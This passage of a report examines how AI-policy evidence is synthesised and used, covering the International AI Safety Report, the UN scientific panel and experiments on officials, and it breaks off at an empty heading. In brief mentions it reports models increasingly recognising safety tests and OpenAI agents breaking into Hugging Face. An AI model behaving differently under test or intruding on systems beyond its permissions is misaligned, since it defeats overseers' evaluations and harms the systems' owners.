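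The simplest way to combine them is a weighted average, in which each study's weight is one divided by the square of its standard error. Suppose one trial finds that the assistant saves 20% of programmers' time, with a standard error of 5 points, and another finds a saving of 8%, with a standard error of 10. The first trial then counts four times as much as the second:

(4 × 20% + 1 × 8%) / 5 = 17.6%

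This assumes that both trials measured the same thing. Aspirin stays the same from one year to the next, but AI assistants change. If one trial tested a 2023 model and the other a 2026 model, the 17.6% figure doesn't apply to any product that people can buy.

In a living review, reviewers keep the same question and rules but repeat the search on a schedule, perhaps monthly, and revise their conclusions as new studies appear. For AI, they would also need a rule for dropping studies of models that people no longer use.

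Much of the evidence on AI also comes from the companies that sell it. UNRIC's *AI explained*, a UN information page, notes that developers conduct many of the safety assessments themselves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) marks references from AI companies with an asterisk, and 11 of the 12 sources in its table of language systems have one. The asterisk is a useful warning, but readers still can't see results that a company never published. Reviewers of drug trials can check public registers for missing results, but there is no comparable register of AI companies' tests.

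Reviewers must also decide how to treat preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites many of them, including one on how often models recognise that they are being tested. Excluding preprints would make a review more reliable but could leave it a year or more out of date.

The two international groups each cover dozens of questions, and their writers rely largely on their own knowledge of the literature and on reviewers to point out what they have missed. Their reports are therefore expert judgement on a whole field, not systematic reviews in the strict sense. This means it matters a great deal who the experts are and who can change what they write.

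### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for the first of these reviews, the International AI Safety Report. It came out in January 2025, and a second edition followed in February 2026. A team of more than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition under Yoshua Bengio, who has ultimate responsibility for it. Outside specialists read early drafts. The team then sent a full draft to senior researchers, civil society groups, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a panel of people nominated by governments and international organisations.

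The nominees gave technical feedback only, and the writers decided which comments to accept, so no government could veto a sentence. The EU, the OECD, the UN and 29 countries, including China, each nominated someone. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, did not. The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, provided the secretariat.

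The contributors include people who disagree in public. Bommasani and Casper, who have argued over how much evidence a government needs before it restricts AI, were both in the writing group. Kapoor, who was also in the writing group, and his co-author Narayanan, a senior adviser, think estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, but Geoffrey Hinton, another senior adviser, has repeatedly warned that the risk is substantial.

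The International AI Safety Report usually deals with disagreement by describing the range of views. On jobs, for example, it reports that some economists expect new work to make up for the losses, while others think automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. For AI progress up to 2030, it treats a slowdown, continuation at the current rate and dramatic acceleration as all plausible. That range rules out almost nothing, so an official could hardly plan from it. The 2026 edition adds four scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which are more specific.

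Bengio and his team dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects from the 2026 edition to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. They found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier, and that models were recognising safety tests more often. Each section lists evidence gaps, and the report makes no policy recommendations.

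The International AI Safety Report had already added two shorter Key Updates because its writers decided that an annual report was too slow. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) introduced the first update and reported that the best score on FrontierMath had risen from about 10% to 25% since the start of the year. The second update, in November, covered risk management. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the number of companies with frameworks for managing AI risks had more than doubled in 2025, but it was still uncertain how well these worked in practice.

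### What governments did with the report

British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources summarises the findings on a web page, *International AI safety report 2026*, and names the Australian on the advisory panel. This shows that the report reached governments, but not that it changed any decisions.

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi was an obvious opportunity for influence. It took place about two weeks after the report was published, and the British minister had said the report would be showcased there. In *Yoshua Bengio*, a Transformer interview published on the day of the launch, Bengio said he didn't expect treaties but hoped the summit would help countries coordinate informally.

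The summit's declaration disappointed people who wanted action on safety. The Oman Observer described its tone on safety risks as cautious. The official text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), organises cooperation around seven themes, starting with developing human capital and broadening access to AI. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes the summit as a shift in the global agenda from AI safety towards adoption and development. The US signed the declaration, though it had refused to sign the previous summit's statement. But the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

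The governments received a thorough account of emerging risks just as many of them were turning to other subjects. The declaration might have been even weaker without the report, but there is no way to test this.

The report's influence is easier to see in the work of other experts. The UN panel cites the 2026 edition and adopts its idea of an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers must either act on thin evidence or wait until it may be too late. The phrase has thus reached every UN member state through the panel's own review. This is conceptual use, but it would be difficult to show that any law so far would have been different without the report.

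### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created its panel in August 2025 and appointed the 40 members in February 2026 for three-year terms. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, writes that they come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. The panel is gender balanced and includes members from all five UN regional groups. Members serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their countries. Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

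The panel first met in March and released a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The report had to be ready before governments discussed AI at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It covers more subjects than Bengio's other review, including human rights, child safety, culture and the environment. It leaves out military AI, which the panel's founding resolution excludes.

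The most useful part for officials may be the list of questions the panel couldn't answer. The research doesn't support a clear conclusion about the effects on jobs, or about whether time saved on individual tasks will make whole economies more productive. The panel also counted more than 40 types of measure for governing AI, from laws to company codes, but found little evidence of how well they work. Legislators therefore can't learn from the report which safeguards to make compulsory, though it does explain why nobody can tell them yet.

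In September the panel published the first of its shorter thematic briefs, about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), says the brief separates what the incident showed from what more capable agents might do later. It does not predict a severe loss of control. But the press release also says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". That is a sweeping conclusion to draw largely from one incident, even with support from wider research, and busy officials are more likely to read the press release than the brief.

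UN officials welcomed the preliminary report. Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the panel's secretariat, said in a United Nations statement that the realities it describes were now "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". But the panel summarises existing research and does not carry out its own tests, and governments can disregard the report.

The response of governments is harder to judge. Germany, Japan and Spain had given the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI money or other help. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), from China's state news agency, reported the co-chairs' warnings at length. The United States objected to global governance before the report came out, but its objection suggests that the panel will have difficulty influencing the government that matters most for frontier AI. The next annual report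 is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report*.

### Comparison with the climate panel

Supporters of both AI reviews often compare them with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research since 1988. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that the IPCC gives governments much more control.

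| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between full assessments | About one year | One year | Six to seven years |
| What governments do | Nominate advisers, who comment on a draft | Appoint the members and may set them tasks | Help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summary |
| Who has the final say on the text | The chair and writers | The panel's members | Experts on the main chapters, governments and experts together on the summary |
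| Shorter updates | Key Updates | Thematic briefs | Occasional special reports |

Governments approve the IPCC's summary line by line. This takes a long time and can weaken the wording, but a government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dismiss the finding later. An AI assessment that began in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, would be coming out about now if it followed the IPCC's timetable. The AI groups publish faster because they skip government approval, but this leaves governments with little commitment to the conclusions.

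Tony Oweke, who wrote the article, represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He recalls that they wanted a loose way for governments to guide the panel and a larger role in nominating its experts, while richer countries fervently opposed any opening for government influence. Oweke took a side in that dispute, but it is reasonable to worry, as he does, that scientists who have no contact with governments may answer questions that no government is asking.

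Independence from technology companies was less controversial in principle. Even so, Oweke counts four panel members whose main jobs are at large US technology companies, while the panel lists two members as coming from the United States. Barring company staff would remove an obvious conflict of interest, but it would also exclude people who know how the newest systems work. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest. The resolution that set up the AI panel included no process for setting such rules.

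Governments also wanted protection from the UN itself, whose agencies compete for money and for control over AI policy. According to Oweke, member states were unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office coordinates the secretariat anyway. As a safeguard, the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on the report's content.

### Consensus and the choice of authors

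The UN panel's report represents a "broad consensus", and no member is expected to endorse every point. Readers therefore know that some members may disagree, but not which ones, about what, or why. An official would want to know, for example, if 38 members accepted a claim about biological weapons but the only two biologists rejected it.

Panels can also reach agreement by choosing words nobody objects to. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticises the panel's definition of AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". He argues that the definition leaves out the people who design and train these systems, and that policies based on it will too. He acknowledges that the report elsewhere identifies design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm. The definition may matter less than he fears if officials read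 the rest of the report, but other documents often copy definitions without the surrounding text.

The panel's defenders can point out that its mandate covers disagreements as well as consensus, and that an honest list of evidence gaps already shows where experts can't agree. Surveys such as LEAP show how widely opinions differ, but usually include less of the reasoning. A review could include both the range of opinion and the reasoning behind it, and could let members sign a short dissent, as judges do.

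The choice of authors is a more serious problem when officials compare the two reviews. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Two more members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. The panel also cites that report as evidence. If both reviews warn that safeguards are falling behind, officials shouldn't treat the warnings as two independent confirmations.

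Bengio also has policy views. He told Transformer that an international agreement on AI was in countries' rational interest, though he said he was speaking as a researcher and not as the report's chair. The narrower scope of the 2026 edition may tilt readers further, since a review of emerging risks covers dangers much more than benefits. The writers say this in the summary, and sceptics such as Narayanan and companies such as Meta had a chance to object to the draft. But advisers have no way to record an objection in the report if the writers reject it. A better check would be to give one important question, such as whether AI helps novices make biological weapons, to two teams with no members in common and compare their answers.

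### Long reports on a fast-moving subject

The 2026 safety report has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to a briefing by the think tank BISI, *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It draws on evidence published before December 2025, so it was two months behind when it came out. The FrontierMath score in the first Key Update had nearly quadrupled within a year. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, and they want governments to track several indicators in real time.

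The best defence of the report is that officials can get the latest scores elsewhere, and that its other findings last longer. For example, developers can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and that will still be true next year. The executive summary is only three pages long, so length isn't much of an obstacle either.

Broader conclusions can become outdated too. In February Bengio and his colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss-of-control scenarios. In September the UN panel, with Bengio as co-chair, announced that the three conditions that could lead to loss of control had come together in a real system. Part of the difference is in the definition. In February the term meant that AI was operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, which excludes the Hugging Face incident because people stopped it. In September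 it meant that people could not reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. An official who read only the two headlines would think that the danger had gone from hypothetical to real in seven months, without knowing that the definition had also changed.

### Reviews written with AI

AI could speed up reviews and perhaps allow governments to keep them up to date. The OECD reports that governments still make limited use of AI to evaluate policies, and that evaluations often arrive too late to inform decisions. It expects that researchers who now write a few reviews from scratch could instead check and build on dozens drafted by AI.

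Most of the easily measured savings in reviewers' work are in screening, when they decide which papers are relevant. The UN panel reports that AI may have cut this work by roughly 60% in some settings. The figure appears to come from a 2024 study in a dentistry journal, so it may not apply to AI policy, where researchers use less consistent terms.

The amount of work saved also doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose a search finds 10,000 papers, of which 100 are relevant, and a program discards 6,000. If five of the discarded papers are relevant, the reviewers keep 95% of the relevant papers and read less than half of the total. A program that discarded 6,000 papers at random would save as much work but lose about 60 relevant ones. Reviewers can estimate the loss by reading a random sample of the discarded papers, but the sample would have to be large because five relevant papers among 6,000 are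 easy to miss.

It also matters which papers the program misses. The UN panel describes machine translations from Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned smallpox into syphilis and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. A program that makes such mistakes could exclude relevant studies from some countries or, worse, include them with the wrong results. The second error happens during extraction, when reviewers copy each study's figures into a common table. One misread decimal point can change the combined estimate, and nobody will notice unless they check the original paper.

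Some groups are building the shared systems that living reviews would need. The Evidence Synthesis Infrastructure Collaborative, an international project, plans to use AI to help produce living reviews of major policy questions. McMaster Health Forum's *Forum working to build and share capacity in AI for policy* describes a common data system that would let reviewers in one country reuse figures already extracted by reviewers in another. The project also planned to launch a continually updated inventory of AI tools for reviewers in 2026. McMaster is a partner in the project and mostly describes plans, so its account doesn't show that officials receive better or faster answers.

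Three language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) drafted most of RAND's review of AGI forecasts, a larger role than screening or extraction. Sarma and colleagues call this an experiment and disclose it at the front of the report. Without a human-drafted version for comparison, a single report can't show whether the models saved time or introduced errors that the human checkers missed. Such errors can be hard to spot because, as the UN panel observes, language models produce fluent text more easily than factual text.

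## Randomised experiments with politicians and officials

The UN panel's report went to every member state, but nobody can observe what those governments would have done without it. Simpler comparisons have the same problem. Suppose 60% of mayors who read a report on a policy go on to adopt the policy, compared with 30% of those who didn't read the report. The report may have persuaded some of them, but mayors already planning the policy also had more reason to read about it.

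Random assignment avoids this problem. If researchers draw lots to decide which mayors receive the report, the two groups will on average start with the same interests, budgets and plans. The mayors who don't receive it show what the others would have done without it, and any difference too large to be chance must come from the report. The method measures only the average effect, so it can't identify which mayors changed their minds. It also needs many people who face the same choice, so researchers have mostly run these experiments on mayors, state legislators and civil servants rather than on presidents.

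### Emails about AI to state legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested whether legislative offices open information about AI policy, which has to happen before it can change a decision. In late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, sending each one of six messages at random. Some messages gave expert information with a fact sheet. Others told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The control messages only introduced the think tank. Each type came in two versions, one about economic and technological competition and one about ethics.

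Schiff and Schiff then measured engagement by counting clicks on the links, and registrations and attendance at a webinar for legislators that December. Compared with the control messages, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, so stories did at least as well as expert information, even on a subject as technical as AI. These increases are relative, so if 5% of offices had responded to the control messages, 6.4% would have responded to expert information and 6.7% to stories.

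Schiff and Schiff report that the ethical messages did as well as the economic ones in both parties. Legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI engaged more. So did those in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, which is a problem for anyone hoping to help the legislatures with the least access to expertise.

Clicks and webinar attendance are weak evidence of how legislators will vote. A click may come from an aide, or from an opponent of regulation who wants to know the other side's arguments. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone learned anything or changed their mind. It also doesn't show that stories are as good a basis for a law as facts, since a legislator can't learn from one wrongful arrest how often facial recognition makes mistakes.

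The results may also be out of date. Schiff and Schiff sent their emails a year before ChatGPT appeared, when few legislators heard much about AI. An email about AI now has far more competition, some of it written by machines. Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025), in *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, cite a 2023 finding that legislators largely can't tell machine-written messages from human ones, and ask how people react once they know that AI may have drafted a message. If legislators respond by ignoring all email from strangers, they will also miss accurate messages.

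### Whether officials believe what they read

Hjort, Moreira, Rao and Santini ran two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. The first, reported in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), measured how much officials wanted research findings and whether the findings changed their beliefs. It involved 764 officials, nearly half of them mayors, at conferences in 2017 and 2018.

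Each official first estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise children's test scores in their own municipality. They could then buy the result of a real trial of such a programme, knowing only where it took place and how many people took part. To pay for it, each official had 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. They named the most tickets they would pay, and a computer drew a price at random. If the price was no higher than their limit, they bought the result at that price. The limit didn't affect the price, so officials had no reason to misstate their limit, much as forecasters have no reason to misstate their forecasts under a proper scoring rule.

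On average, officials were willing to give up to 45 lottery tickets for the research, worth about $36 judging by what they would accept in gift cards, and 99% would give up at least some. They offered 9% more for the larger trials. But the tickets were their own, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have spent municipal money on the research or taken an evening to look for it themselves.

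The price was usually zero, so at least 80% of participants saw the result whatever they had offered. This let the researchers study the beliefs of nearly everyone, including officials with little interest in research. On average, officials gave about one-third of the weight to the trial and two-thirds to their earlier estimate. Someone who expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations (the usual unit for test scores) and read that a trial had found 0.1 would typically move to about 0.3.

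Officials varied much more than this average suggests. About 28% didn't change their estimates at all, 15% moved away from the trial's result and 13% overshot it, though some of this was rounding, because they could answer only in steps of 0.1. Officials also gave too little weight to sample size. A trial in Colombia had 11 times as many participants as one in Jamaica, so on a simple statistical model its result should have counted 11 times as much relative to the official's earlier estimate, but it counted only 1.8 times as much. Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials favoured results that confirmed their existing views.

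Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, looked more closely at how people handle uncertainty. They recruited most of their 400 participants at workshops and offices of two development banks. Only about a fifth worked on policy in governments, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers. Each participant assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme, such as school meals, on school enrolment, and then saw two hypothetical results. Vivalt and Coville randomised whether the more surprising result was above or below what the participant had expected, and whether the confidence intervals were wide, narrow or missing.

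Participants revised their estimates more in response to good news than to bad news. Good news received 17 percentage points more weight in one version of the analysis. The gap was 8 points, and could have been chance, in another version that left out more of the unusual answers. Participants also paid too little attention to the width of the confidence intervals, though this result was less consistent. Vivalt and Coville calculate that after six studies a typical participant would expect a programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 percentage points when the evidence supported 4.1, and that the participant's 95% confidence range would be about a third too narrow. The Brazilian officials did not favour good news, so this may not be a general habit of policymakers.

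Ignoring confidence intervals would be a serious problem with AI measurements such as METR's time horizons, where the intervals can be very wide. Vivalt and Coville found that people responded more to precision when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent intervals. METR might therefore convey its uncertainty better by telling officials that it had timed people on only five of its long tasks.

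Participants did respond to uncertainty when they had real money to allocate. Vivalt and Coville asked 308 of them to divide funds between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and promised to carry out one person's choice. Participants saw real results for cash transfers, chosen at random. Those who saw estimates one point higher gave cash transfers 7.1 percentage points more of the money. Those who saw wide confidence intervals gave them 8.4 points less and put 5.7 points more into further research. In effect, this second group gave up some programme money to learn more, whereas the Brazilian officials had given up only their own lottery tickets.

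### Whether officials respond to size

Officials may believe a number without letting it affect their decisions much. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, studied this with 191 mostly senior employees of 22 US federal agencies. Each read descriptions of six hypothetical programmes and chose the highest cost at which they would support funding each one. Toma and Bell randomly varied how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it changed a final outcome or only an intermediate one.

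Officials' valuations of programmes rose much more slowly than the programmes' benefits. Toma and Bell measure this with an elasticity, which would be 1 if valuations rose in proportion to benefits. They found an elasticity of 0.33, so officials valued a programme with ten times the benefit only about twice as highly. Showing officials two versions of a programme side by side made their valuations more responsive to benefits, as did a calculator that converted the total cost into an annual cost per person helped.

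| How officials saw the programme | Elasticity | Rise in valuation when the benefit is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.33 | 2.1 times |
| Alone, with the calculator | 0.53 | 3.4 times |
| Beside another version | 0.59 | 3.9 times |

The calculator added no new facts, so its effect suggests that the arithmetic was part of the problem. Officials may also have good reasons for valuations that rise slowly, such as a limited budget. The response rate was 13%, and people who volunteer for a survey about evidence are probably better at using it than their colleagues.

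The same difficulty could arise with AI forecasts, although none were involved here. A regulator may read that one model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, read a month later that another has a 0.1% chance, and treat both risks as "low". Showing the two estimates side by side, with the expected loss from each, would make the tenfold difference harder to miss.

Stating a probability as a number rather than in words can affect a decision. Friedman, Zeckhauser and the psychologist Jennifer Lerner ran survey experiments on national security professionals, who were less willing to support risky action and more willing to gather further information when they received probabilities as numbers. But when the professionals had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were least accurate. A government that wants numerical forecasts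 might therefore do better to get them from people whose past forecasts have been scored than to require them from every analyst.

### From belief to policy

The second Brazilian experiment tracked whether officials acted on research findings. In late 2016, newly elected mayors gathered in Brasília for a convention held every four years. Hjort and colleagues randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 whose municipalities had 5,000 to 100,000 people, and invited them to a 45-minute session on raising tax revenue. A local presenter explained that, in several trials, letters reminding people to pay their taxes had raised compliance. In Peru, for example, a simple letter had raised it by 10%, and one adding that most people pay on time had raised it by 20%. The mayors took home a printed summary.

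Interviewers who didn't know which group each mayor had been in telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. They reached at least one official in 81% of them. In the group that had received no invitation, 32% of municipalities were using reminders. Attending the session raised the figure by about 10 percentage points.

The 10-point increase applies only to mayors who attended, who made up 38% of those invited. Younger and better-educated mayors were more likely to attend, so comparing attendees directly with other mayors would have mixed the effect of attending with existing differences between the groups. Hjort and colleagues instead compared all the mayors they had invited with all those they hadn't, then scaled up the difference to account for invited mayors who didn't attend. This implies that an invitation raised adoption by only about four points (0.38 × 10.3). The 10-point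 estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21.

The mayors could have exaggerated to please the researchers, but tax officials, who hadn't attended, reported an effect of the same size. The gap between people's estimates of the letters' effect and the 12% figure given in the session was also a fifth smaller than in the other group, and the tax officials' beliefs had changed along with the mayors'. It is less clear that the evidence itself persuaded the mayors. Some may only have needed to hear of the idea, and Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a bare recommendation might have worked as well.

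Reminder letters are close to the best case for research changing policy. They cost little and bring in money that the mayor can spend. No organised group opposes them, and a Brazilian mayor can introduce them without anyone's permission. The researchers could present several trials with consistent results, and mayors already trusted the organisation that hosted the session. Even so, most of the mayors who attended would either have used reminders anyway or still weren't using them up to two years later.

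A law requiring audits of AI models has almost none of these advantages. Developers would have to pay for the audits and might lobby against them. A legislator would need a majority, and then an agency with the staff to enforce the law. No trials have shown that audits reduce harm. The 10-point effect is therefore a poor guide to what a briefing on AI regulation would achieve. It may be a better guide for small administrative steps, such as adding a question about incident reporting to the form that a city's software suppliers already fill in.

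Evidence on legislators is more mixed. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, randomly assigned state legislators to receive research on proposals they were about to consider. According to the Niskanen Center, a US think tank that interviewed Zelizer, both the briefed legislators and their office mates changed their behaviour. This helps people who have time to brief only a few legislators, but it makes the effect of a briefing harder to measure. If a briefing raised support for a bill by ten points among briefed legislators and by four points among their unbriefed office mates, a simple comparison of the two groups would put the effect at six points.

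Other experiments, in which lobbyists gave legislators expert information, have not reliably found that it changes what legislators do. But Toma and Bell cite a 2021 study by Crowley and colleagues in which outreach to encourage legislators to use research was effective. Personal contact may partly explain this, since a briefing from someone a legislator can question is very different from an email. Beliefs can also change before policy does. In *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, Briscese and List report that policymakers who had been too optimistic about a widely used programme revised their views after a large field experiment showed that it didn't work.

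### Cities that ignored their own results

Governments often do nothing with the results of trials they run themselves, even though they have already shown some interest in the answer and the evidence is local. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) checked what happened after 73 randomised trials that 67 departments in 30 US cities had run between 2015 and 2019. The cities ran the trials with a national "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes to the messages governments send people. They had adopted a tested message in 27% of cases.

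The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a message. Collins reports in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* that cities adopted 25% of the messages that had seemed to do harm, 25% of those with a positive but statistically insignificant effect, and 30% of those with a significant positive effect. Adoption rose with the size of the effect, from 17% in the bottom third of trials to 38% in the top third, but there were too few trials to tell whether this was a real relationship or chance.

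The best predictor of adoption was whether the city had been sending the message before the trial. Cities often kept new wording for a letter they already sent, but usually stopped sending a letter that the trial had introduced. Cost doesn't seem to be the reason, because DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing to send. They attribute it to organisational inertia. Experts and practitioners who tried to predict the results expected evidence to matter more than it did.

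This study is weaker evidence about causes than the Brazilian one because, although the cities' trials randomly assigned residents to different messages, nobody randomly assigned strong or weak results to the cities. Departments that tested an existing letter may also have differed in other ways from those that created a new one. The headline figures measure different things, since 27% is the share of trials that led to adoption, while the Brazilian study's 10 points are the increase that information caused.

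Still, the pattern suggests that people producing evidence on AI should find out what an agency already does. If a finding shows how to improve a test the agency runs every month, the agency only has to change the test, whereas setting up a new office would require it to secure funding and hire staff, possibly with an election in between.

### The missing trial of forecasts

None of these experiments gave officials a forecast relevant to a real decision and then recorded what they decided. In 2026 Vivalt, who also works on a platform that collects forecasts of research results, was running a randomised trial of whether forecasts change decisions and knew of no others. She expected the vast majority of organisations interested in forecasting to do nothing substantive with it.

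The studies of research findings can't fill this gap. The Brazilian officials learned what had happened to children in a real programme. A forecast is only someone's judgement of what will happen, and it may stop being useful within months. Officials might therefore give it less than one-third of the weight, or more if the forecaster had an excellent record.

A trial on AI policy would need many public bodies or officials facing the same decision. No experiment could have randomised the Commerce Department's order of June 2026, because it was a single decision by a single body. Even the 50 states are too few. If a forecast raised the share of bodies adopting a measure from 30% to 40%, researchers would need about 350 bodies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more than 2,000 in each group if only two in five of the bodies sent the forecast opened it.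 State legislators deciding whether to co-sponsor a bill are numerous enough, and so are local governments, many of which have to decide whether to audit the AI tools they buy.

For the audits, the researchers would first ask each local government what it planned to do, how likely it thought a serious failure was, and how likely a failure would have to be before it would pay for an audit. One group would then receive an ordinary briefing. A second would receive the same briefing with a forecast of the chance of failure, and a third would receive two forecasts, one with an audit and one without. A fourth group should receive a plain recommendation to audit, to settle the question that the Brazilian experiment left open.

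The total number of audits would be a poor measure of whether the forecasts worked. If half the governments learned that their risk was higher than they had thought and half that it was lower, audits could rise in the first half and fall by as much in the second, leaving the total unchanged even though every government had used its forecast. The researchers should therefore prepare forecasts for every government, including those that won't see them. They could then look at the cases in which the forecast and the government's earlier estimate fell on opposite sides of its threshold, and compare how often governments changed their plans with and without seeing the forecast.

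Forecasts could change a government's plans for the worse. If each government could afford to audit only ten of its 100 AI tools, the researchers could count the serious faults that the audits found. If governments with forecasts found three faults in ten audits and the others found two, that would suggest the forecasts had helped them choose which tools to audit. Independent engineers would also have to check a random sample of the remaining tools, because a forecast could steer every government towards the same familiar fault and leave worse ones undiscovered.

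A cheaper version could start with hypothetical decisions. *Policymakers Lab* describes an existing University of Warwick panel of public servants and politicians from around the world who answer short online surveys for researchers. An experiment there could compare ways of presenting a forecast before anyone paid for a trial with thousands of local governments. The results would probably overstate the effect on real decisions, because a survey respondent can approve an audit without finding the money for it or persuading a colleague who disagrees.

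## Forecasting programmes inside governments

Researchers are still waiting for a trial of whether forecasts change officials' decisions, but they can study governments that have already tried to use forecasts. Four programmes have left enough records to compare. Most of their questions were about wars, elections and public services, but at least two programmes also included questions about AI.

### The US intelligence market

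In 2010 American intelligence officials opened a prediction market on the government's classified network so that analysts in different agencies could quickly settle on a shared probability. Users traded points instead of money to avoid possible conflicts of interest. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* that about 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts. One of their interviewees estimated that analysts had cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports during its lifetime.

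The main evidence on the market's accuracy comes from 99 questions that researchers drew from 41 intelligence reports. The reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence" instead of numbers, so experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they seemed to imply. On average, the market's forecasts were 30 percentage points away from the outcome and the reports' were 42 points away. The market had newer information, because its questions opened at least 13 days after the reports came out. But even after the analysts adjusted the reports' forecasts for recent news, those forecasts were still 39 points away.

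Vague wording made the reports hard to score. Two or more readers assessed 83 of the questions, and their interpretations differed by 50 points or more on 22 of them. The market's numbers were clearer but badly calibrated. It gave 15 events a probability between 60% and 80%, and only four of them happened.

*Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (2019) objects that the comparison favoured the market. The market's forecasters had chosen to take part, could revise their forecasts and received feedback on their accuracy, while an analyst answering an urgent request may get only one attempt. This is a good reason not to credit the trading mechanism with the whole advantage, though an official who just wanted the more accurate forecast might not care what made it more accurate.

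From 2010 to 2015 IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, also funded the tournament that made superforecasters famous. Samotin and colleagues describe the winning team's forecasts as more accurate than the market's, but IFP found a fairer comparison in which the gap was 10% and could have been due to chance. None of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of a finished intelligence report that had used forecasts of this kind. The agencies did circulate the winning team's training course to their analysts.

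The market closed in 2020 after nobody would take charge of it. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates assessments across the agencies, ran it for a time and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was outside their research mission, and the funding expired. A useful tool could have closed for the same reasons, but if senior officials had relied on it, someone would probably have taken it over.

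### Cosmic Bazaar

The British government launched its own programme, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020 to improve its intelligence analysis. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies logging on each morning to forecast events, such as whether China would invade Taiwan by a certain date. Within a year, 1,300 people had made more than 10,000 forecasts, though only about 200 took part regularly. According to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, participants forecast anonymously, which presumably made it easier for junior officials to contradict senior ones.

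Cosmic Bazaar ranked its users by accuracy, which showed who forecast best but not whether the crowd as a whole did better than the government's ordinary assessments. In 2022 Samotin and colleagues were still recommending the site as a subject for future research.

In February 2023, Cosmic Bazaar, a British site, and INFER, an American programme, agreed to put the same questions on subjects including biofuels and AI to their separate crowds. Cosmic Bazaar had 2,000 forecasters by then, according to INFER (2023). When the programmes announced the partnership, a researcher at INFER said both had had a positive impact on policy, but gave no example.

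It is unclear what became of Cosmic Bazaar. The head of the Swift Centre, an organisation that helps institutions use forecasts, has written that the UK closed its internal forecasting market. Yet in August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) invited companies to express interest in supplying an off-the-shelf crowd forecasting platform for "high priority questions related to analysis and assessment". The notice doesn't show whether the government bought one.

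### INFER and the RAND Forecasting Initiative

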